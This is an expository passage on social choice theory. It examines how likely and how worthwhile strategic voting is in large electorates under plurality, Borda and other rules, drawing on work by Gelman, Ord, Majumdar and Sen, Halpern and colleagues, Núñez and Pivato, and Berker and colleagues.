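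Gelman and colleagues attribute the difference to local, regional and national swings, such as those caused by a recession or a scandal, which move many voters in the same direction. California had 38 times as many voters as Vermont in the 2000 presidential election. If California behaved like 38 independent Vermonts, its vote share would vary only about a sixth as much as Vermont's, but it was not noticeably easier to predict.

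They also checked this explanation with a simulation. They took the presidential vote in each congressional district and shifted each year's results so that the national vote was exactly even. Then they shuffled the districts at random among the states, which removed any regional pattern. In these artificial elections the best-fitting α was −0.494, almost exactly what independent voting predicts. I find this the most convincing part of their evidence, because the same votes follow the square-root rule once the national and regional swings are removed.

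Forecasts lead to a similar conclusion about presidential elections. Gelman, Gary King and John Boscardin used information available before each election to estimate the chance that one vote in a given state would decide the presidency. Across postwar elections up to 1992, the chance hardly varied with state size, though it was slightly higher in the smallest states, which get at least three electoral votes regardless of population. By contrast, Banzhaf's coin-toss calculation had given New Yorkers almost twice the influence of Alaskans.

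The chance of casting a decisive vote can't be much lower than 1/n either, unless one candidate is almost certain to win. The philosopher Toby Ord gives a short argument for this in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024). It applies to two-candidate elections decided by simple majority and uses just the number of voters and the underdog's chance of winning, u. It assumes only that the probability distribution of the vote share has a single peak.

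Suppose the peak is on the favourite's side of 50%. Then the density never rises from an even split to a landslide for the underdog. The underdog wins only in that half of the range, so the underdog's chance of winning, u, is at most half the density at 50%. The density at 50% is therefore at least 2u, and dividing by n gives a chance of a decisive vote of at least about 2u/n. If the peak is on the underdog's side, the same reasoning gives a higher minimum. With 100,000 voters and an underdog who has a 10% chance of winning, a vote has at least about a one in 500,000 chance of being decisive.

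The exponentially small figures for 51% support are consistent with this minimum. With a million independent voters and support known to be exactly 51%, the underdog has practically no chance of winning, so u is also close to zero. The outcome of a real election is seldom that certain in advance.

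## What a small chance of manipulating implies for incentives

Manipulating an election takes some effort, because a voter has to learn roughly how others will vote and then work out which false ballot would help. Baharad and Neeman argue that if this takes even a little effort, scoring rules are safe from manipulation in large electorates and should work well whether or not voters are honest.

Let c be the cost of looking for a successful false ballot, g the value to the voter of the better winner, and p the chance that this particular voter can manipulate. Looking is worthwhile only if

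p × g > c.

For plurality with three candidates under impartial culture, p is about 0.244/√n, so the condition becomes

n < (0.244 × g/c)².

Suppose the better winner is worth $1,000 to the voter and the search costs $10 worth of time. The search is then worth its cost only in electorates of up to about 600 people. With 10,000 voters, the expected gain is $2.44, and with a million it is 24 cents. Using the share of manipulable profiles for p would give $14.66 with 10,000 voters and wrongly suggest that the search is worthwhile. That share includes every profile in which at least one voter can manipulate, and in most of those profiles this particular voter cannot.

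*The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (2026) makes a similar argument about the size of the gain instead of its probability. It examines rules that return a full ranking of the candidates, and the largest factor by which a voter could multiply their utility by lying. If that factor is close to one, lying may not be worth the effort even for a voter who knows it would help.

The weak point in the cost argument is that c can be close to zero. Under plurality, a supporter of the third candidate who has heard which two are ahead already knows which false ballot might help.

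### Comparing near-ties with one another

An honest ballot, like a manipulative one, changes the result only in a near-tie. Núñez and Pivato, in *Truth-revealing voting rules for large populations*, note that a voter's best ballot depends only on the cases where it changes the result. Someone who has already decided to vote must therefore compare the different near-ties with one another, however rare they all are.

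Take a plurality voter who ranks x first, y second and z third, and who values x at 1, z at 0 and y at some v in between. Let t(x,y) be the chance that one extra vote decides between x and y, and similarly for the other pairs. Compared with staying at home, voting for x is worth t(x,z) + (1 − v) × t(x,y). Voting for y is worth v × t(y,z) − (1 − v) × t(x,y), because it might defeat x. So the false ballot is better when

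v × t(y,z) > t(x,z) + 2(1 − v) × t(x,y).

Under impartial culture, each of these chances is a constant times 1/√n, and in a large electorate the constants are equal. Dividing by the common value reduces the condition for voting for y to v > 1 + 2(1 − v), which is never true because v is below 1. The voter should therefore be honest, but not because near-ties are rare, since the factor 1/√n cancels. If near-ties involving x were ten times rarer than those between y and z, the condition would be v > 0.1 + 0.2(1 − v), and the voter should vote for y whenever v is above 0.25.

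A larger electorate can strengthen the incentive to lie. Suppose a voter prefers x to y and y to z, and 1,000 other people vote independently, with 40% support each for y and z and 20% for x. The chance that the gap between y and z is exactly the one at which this voter can manipulate is about 1.4%. The chance that x is level with the leader is below 10⁻²⁰, so the voter should choose y even if y is only slightly better than z.

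A defender of the cost argument can reply that the expected gain from lying is still tiny. Núñez and Pivato cite Gabriel Carroll's argument that most voters will be sincere if this gain is too small. For example, a voter who would give up $3 to avoid voting dishonestly will not vote dishonestly for an expected gain of $2.44. That seems right for a voter who values honesty, but other small motives, such as a dislike of "wasting" a vote, can lead a voter to vote dishonestly.

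The reply also assumes that voters care only about themselves. If a voter thinks the better winner is worth $1 to each of the n people in the electorate, the expected benefit of being able to manipulate is about 0.244√n dollars, which is $24 with 10,000 voters and $244 with a million.

### Honesty when the other votes are unknown

At a manipulable profile, some voter would have a reason to lie if they knew the profile, but a voter who knows only that the other votes are random may have none. *Ordinal Bayesian Incentive Compatible Representations of Committees* (d'Aspremont and Peleg, 1988) introduced ordinal Bayesian incentive compatibility (OBIC) as a standard for this situation.

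Ordinal Bayesian incentive compatibility (OBIC) is defined relative to a belief about the other voters' rankings and assumes that those voters vote honestly. A rule is OBIC under that belief if no voter can raise their expected utility by casting a false ballot, whatever utilities fit their ranking. Equivalently, an honest ballot must maximize the voter's chance of electing their favourite, their chance of electing one of their top two, and so on down the ranking.

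The three-voter plurality election with alphabetical tie-breaking shows how a small chance of manipulating differs from no chance. Suppose voter 3 ranks c first, b second and a last, and believes the other two voters are equally likely to hold any ranking.

| First choices of the other two | Chance | Winner if voter 3 votes for c | Winner if voter 3 votes for b |
|---|---|---|---|
| One a, one b | 2/9 | a | b |
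| One a, one c | 2/9 | c | a |
| One b, one c | 2/9 | c | b |
| Both the same | 3/9 | Their choice | Their choice |

The false ballot helps in the first case and hurts in the next two. Overall, it moves four ninths of the probability from c to b and leaves a's chance at one third. Voter 3 should therefore vote honestly, even though the false ballot would help if the others turn out to favour a and b.

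Majumdar and Sen (2004), in *Ordinally Bayesian Incentive Compatible Voting Rules*, proved that a large class of rules is OBIC under uniform beliefs. According to Mishra (2014), in *A Foundation for Dominant Strategy Voting Mechanisms*, the class includes every neutral rule that satisfies elementary monotonicity, which means that a winning candidate still wins if one voter moves that candidate up one place. Borda and plurality both have this property.

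If the rule treats all candidates alike and the other votes are uniformly random, a candidate's chance of winning depends only on where the voter ranks that candidate. By monotonicity, ranking a candidate higher never lowers that chance. The voter therefore gives their top k candidates the best total chance of winning by ranking them in the top k places. The honest ballot does this for every k at once, which is why the result holds.

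This argument holds for any number of voters and doesn't use the 1/√n bound. Voters' ignorance can also prevent manipulation under a rule that violates the bound. Under Baharad and Neeman's parity rule, a voter named in advance can manipulate about 4.4% of the time, however large the electorate. But a voter who doesn't know whether an odd or even number of voters rank a first has almost no idea whether changing that number would help or hurt.

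*Ordinal versus Cardinal Voting Rules* (Kim, 2013) proves a related result for voters whose utilities are independent and distributed symmetrically across candidates. If a rule A is based on rankings and no other such rule would give every voter a higher expected utility, then some rule based on rankings gives each voter the same expected utility as A and makes honesty optimal.

Uniform beliefs are a special case, though. Majumdar and Sen also considered "generic" independent beliefs, under which no two sets of profiles for the other voters have the same probability. Almost all independent beliefs are generic. Under such beliefs, with at least three candidates, a rule that respects unanimity is ordinally Bayesian incentive compatible (OBIC) only if it is a dictatorship.

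In the three-voter example, the problem comes from a's chance of winning, which was exactly equal for the two ballots. Suppose voter 3 now thinks that each of the others favours b with probability 34%, and a and c with 33% each. Voting for b instead of c lowers a's chance from 33.3% to 32.7%. This makes lying worthwhile, but only for a voter who is almost indifferent between b and c, with c's advantage over b less than about 1.5% of b's advantage over a. So the negative theorem is partly a result of how strict OBIC is, since it requires honesty to be optimal even for nearly indifferent voters, however little they gain by lying.

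### Voters who expect others to agree with them

In *Strategyproof Voting under Correlated Beliefs* (2023), Halpern, Li and Procaccia objected that independent beliefs are unrealistic. In a large electorate, a voter who believes that others vote independently would be almost certain of each candidate's share of the vote, whereas a real voter might expect a candidate to get anywhere from 45% to 55%. Voters may also treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's.

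One model of such beliefs is the Mallows model, which assumes that there is a "true" ranking and that each voter's ranking is a noisy copy of it. A ranking that disagrees with the true one on d pairs of candidates has probability proportional to φᵈ, where φ is below 1 when voters tend to agree. A voter may be certain that their own ranking is the true one, or may treat it only as evidence about the true one.

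In either case, the voter expects their favourite to do better than other candidates, all else being equal. Halpern and colleagues prove that plurality is OBIC under every belief with this property. In the earlier inequality, this property makes t(x,z) at least as large as t(y,z), so voting for y can't be better than voting honestly for x.

No other scoring rule passes this test for three candidates once there are enough voters, and Borda fails with any number of voters. A Borda voter who ranks a, b, c and expects others to rank them roughly the same way will see b as the main threat to a. Reporting a, c, b hurts b and carries little risk if c is unlikely to win. Plurality counts only first places, so the same false ballot has no effect. Halpern and colleagues also found Mallows beliefs under which Copeland and maximin fail with few voters.

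They regard their condition on beliefs as quite weak, and it is for people judging the same facts. But a supporter of a small party usually knows that most people disagree, and so expects t(y,z) to be much larger than t(x,z). This is exactly the kind of voter who has an incentive under plurality to vote for someone else.

### What polls change

D'Aspremont and Peleg proved that a rule is OBIC under every possible belief only if nobody can ever manipulate it. If a voter can manipulate some profile, honesty is not optimal under the belief that assigns probability 1 to that profile. Protection that depends on voters not knowing how others will vote therefore disappears as they learn.

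In a committee of nine, a show of hands before the ballot can reveal the exact count, but a poll of a large electorate leaves it uncertain. If a poll of 1,000 people in an electorate of 10,000 puts y and z at 40% each, the gap between them still has a standard deviation of roughly 300 votes. The chance that the gap is exactly the one at which a supporter of x can manipulate is only about 0.13%.

But the poll does show that x is out of contention, and a supporter of x needs to know only that to prefer voting for y. The poll also means that finding a useful false ballot takes almost no effort. The argument that manipulation isn't worth the effort is therefore weakest in a close race with good polls, where an opportunity to manipulate is also most likely to arise. Polls can mislead, though, because people may answer them strategically or change their minds.

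### Too many voters with the same idea

Voters who learn of an opportunity to manipulate from the same poll may all act on it, and this can backfire. Slinko and White suppose that voters know one another's preferences but cannot coordinate and do not know who will vote strategically. They call a strategic vote unsafe if it could make the result worse for the voter, depending on how many like-minded voters vote the same way.

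In one of their examples, 94 people vote under Borda. Honest ballots give b 99 points, a 96 and c 87. Seventeen voters rank a, b, c, and each considers reporting a, c, b, which takes a point from b and gives it to c. If between four and eight of them do so, a wins, as they hoped. If ten or more do so, c wins, which is the worst result for them. If each of the 17 decides by tossing a coin, they succeed about 49% of the time and elect c about 31% of the time. (In nearly all the remaining cases, exactly nine switch, and a and c tie for first place.)

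In a large Borda election, there is a greater danger that voters who manipulate in the same way will elect the candidate they like least. With three candidates and 10,000 voters under impartial culture, about 1,667 voters rank the candidates a, b, c. If a tenth of them put c above b to help a beat b, c gains about 167 points on a, while the typical gap between two candidates is about 141. A voter who expects many others to manipulate in the same way therefore has good reason to vote honestly.

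Slinko and White observe that such accidents are more likely when the honest result is close to a tie, so they provide some protection in the elections where polls remove it. But this protection doesn't apply to every rule or every voter. Under plurality with three candidates and a fixed tie-break order, only voters whose last choice is winning can gain by lying, so the result can't get worse for them however many of them switch. In the Borda example, voters who rank a, c, b can safely report c, a, b, because b is winning and is their last choice. If at least 13 of them do this, c wins.

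### When a changed result affects everyone

Even if no individual has much reason to manipulate, the total cost to society could be large. *Semi-Random Impossibilities of Condorcet Criterion* (Xia, 2021) makes this point about violations of desirable principles, such as electing the Condorcet winner. If each violation leads to a new vote, its cost is proportional to n. When the probability of a violation is of order 1/√n, the expected cost is of order √n, which grows with the electorate.

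The same arithmetic applies to manipulation, but the right probability is the share of manipulable profiles, since it doesn't matter which voter can manipulate. Suppose every manipulable plurality election had to be rerun at a cost of $5 per voter. The expected cost would rise from about $733 with 10,000 voters to $7,330 with a million, but the expected cost per voter would fall from about 7 cents to 0.7 cents.

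In Xia's other example, everyone complains about the violation on social media and each complaint bothers everyone. The total harm is then of order n² and the expected harm is of order n^1.5, so even the expected harm per person grows like √n. Xia's 2023 paper therefore describes the 1/√n rate as good news about manipulation if dealing with it takes society few resources, and bad news if it takes many.

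These calculations give an upper limit on the harm, because in many manipulable elections nobody will manipulate. The damage from electing the wrong candidate may also be small. Under Borda, one voter can only replace the winner with someone who has almost as many points, so total satisfaction hardly changes if each place on a ballot represents an equal step in satisfaction. Baharad and Neeman report from a companion paper that, if voters are suitably rational, manipulating a scoring rule with strictly increasing points never elects a candidate when every voter prefers the same other candidate. Manipulation under plurality can elect such a candidate.

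William Riker's objection, which Baharad and Neeman quote, is that strategic voting obscures the process of social choice, since the outcome may reflect the manipulators' skill or luck. A near-tie between the candidates' totals doesn't limit this kind of harm.

### Random checks on voters

Núñez and Pivato try to use the rarity of near-ties to guarantee that voters are honest. Their version of the Borda rule elects the ordinary Borda winner with probability 1 − q. With probability q, a lottery picks one voter and two candidates at random, and elects whichever of the two that voter ranked higher. If that voter lied about the pair, the candidate they like less wins. Núñez and Pivato compare this to how random audits discourage tax evasion.

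The check affects a given voter with probability q/n, and that chance has to be enough to outweigh the possible gain from lying in a near-tie. Núñez and Pivato also want q to shrink to zero as n grows, so that the lottery rarely decides a large election. They prove that both are possible if n times the chance of a near-tie tends to zero, whatever reasonable belief a voter holds.

Impartial culture fails this condition, since n × 1/√n = √n, which grows without limit. Núñez and Pivato don't consider this a real shortcoming because they find impartial culture implausible. (Under uniform beliefs, the lottery is also unnecessary for neutral, monotonic rules, which are already OBIC.)

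But the condition excludes more realistic beliefs too. If every possible vote share is equally likely, the chance of a near-tie is of order 1/n, and n times this chance tends to a positive constant. Ord's argument about decisive votes extends the problem to any two-candidate race with a single-peaked distribution in which the underdog keeps a fixed chance of winning. If that chance is 10%, the probability of a near-tie is at least about 0.2/n. With three candidates, the check picks a given voter and a given pair with probability q/(3n). If a voter can gain as much in a near-tie as they can lose in a check, honesty is guaranteed only if q/(1 − q) is above 0.6, which means the lottery would decide more than a third of all elections.

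In Núñez and Pivato's main example of beliefs that satisfy the condition, a voter expects a clear margin between every two candidates. They also offer a condition for evenly matched candidates, which requires the spread of the score gap to grow faster than n. No election can meet it, because in their model each voter gives each candidate at most one point, so the gap can't exceed n. The method therefore works when voters are practically certain who will win, and offers much less in close races.

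Birrell and Pass (2011) show in *Approximately Strategy-Proof Voting* that every deterministic voting rule has a randomized approximation that is approximately strategy-proof.

### How many honest votes a lie is worth

All of these arguments depend on what voters believe about one another. *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?* (Berker, Conitzer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that needs only the voters' rankings, not probabilities or utilities. It compares lying with voting honestly and bringing along extra voters who have the same ranking. A rule's "manipulation leverage" is the number of extra honest votes needed to guarantee a result at least as good as the best lie in every profile with n voters.

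Their example with four candidates works out as follows for 13 voters.

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 (the potential liar) | a, b, c, d |
| 1 | d, a, b, c |
| 3 | b, c, d, a |
| 3 | c, d, a, b |
| 5 | d, c, b, a |

Candidate d wins under both Borda and instant-runoff voting. If the first voter instead reports c, a, b, d, then c wins under both rules. Under Borda, c was only one point behind d, and two extra honest copies of the first voter's ballot would also have elected c. Under instant-runoff voting, extra honest copies first help a, and d can still win with 11 of them if ties are broken in its favor. The voter is guaranteed a better result only with 12 copies, which give the honest ranking a majority.

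Berker and colleagues prove that the leverage of Borda is exactly m − 2, however many people vote. To see why m − 2 extra copies of the honest ballot are enough, suppose a lie elects y. The lie can give y at most m − 1 points more than any candidate the voter likes less. An honest ballot gives y at least one point more than each of those candidates, so the voter's own honest ballot and m − 2 copies together give y at least m − 1 points more. The winner must then be y or someone the voter likes better. With three candidates, a lie under Borda is therefore never worth more than one extra honest vote.

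Under plurality, the leverage is (n − 1)/2, rounded up. If the other voters split almost evenly between y and z, a supporter of x can elect y with one false vote, while extra honest votes go to x, who needs about n/2 votes to win. The leverage is n − 1 for instant-runoff voting and at least (n − 1)/2 for Condorcet-consistent rules that treat voters alike. For scoring rules that give first and second place equal points, no number of extra honest votes is always enough. Berker and colleagues also prove that no rule that treats voters alike and lets every candidate win in some profile has leverage below m − 2 for all n.

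This comparison avoids the problem of the cancelling 1/√n, because an extra honest vote, like a lie, matters only when the result is close. It also gives another version of the argument about the effort of lying. If lying takes more effort than bringing m − 2 like-minded neighbours to the polls, a Borda voter does better to bring the neighbours. When every voter can add that many honest votes, voting honestly and adding them is at least as good as lying, whatever the others do. For rules without a fixed limit, honest voting by everyone may not be an equilibrium, however many extra votes each voter can add, even with three voters.

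However, the measure describes only the worst profile, not how often such profiles occur. Instant-runoff voting has close to the highest leverage among the common rules, yet in about 96% of the profiles in Durand's data on real preferences, no coalition of any size could manipulate it. A voter under that rule may rarely find a lie that works, but a successful lie can be worth as much as a majority of the electorate.
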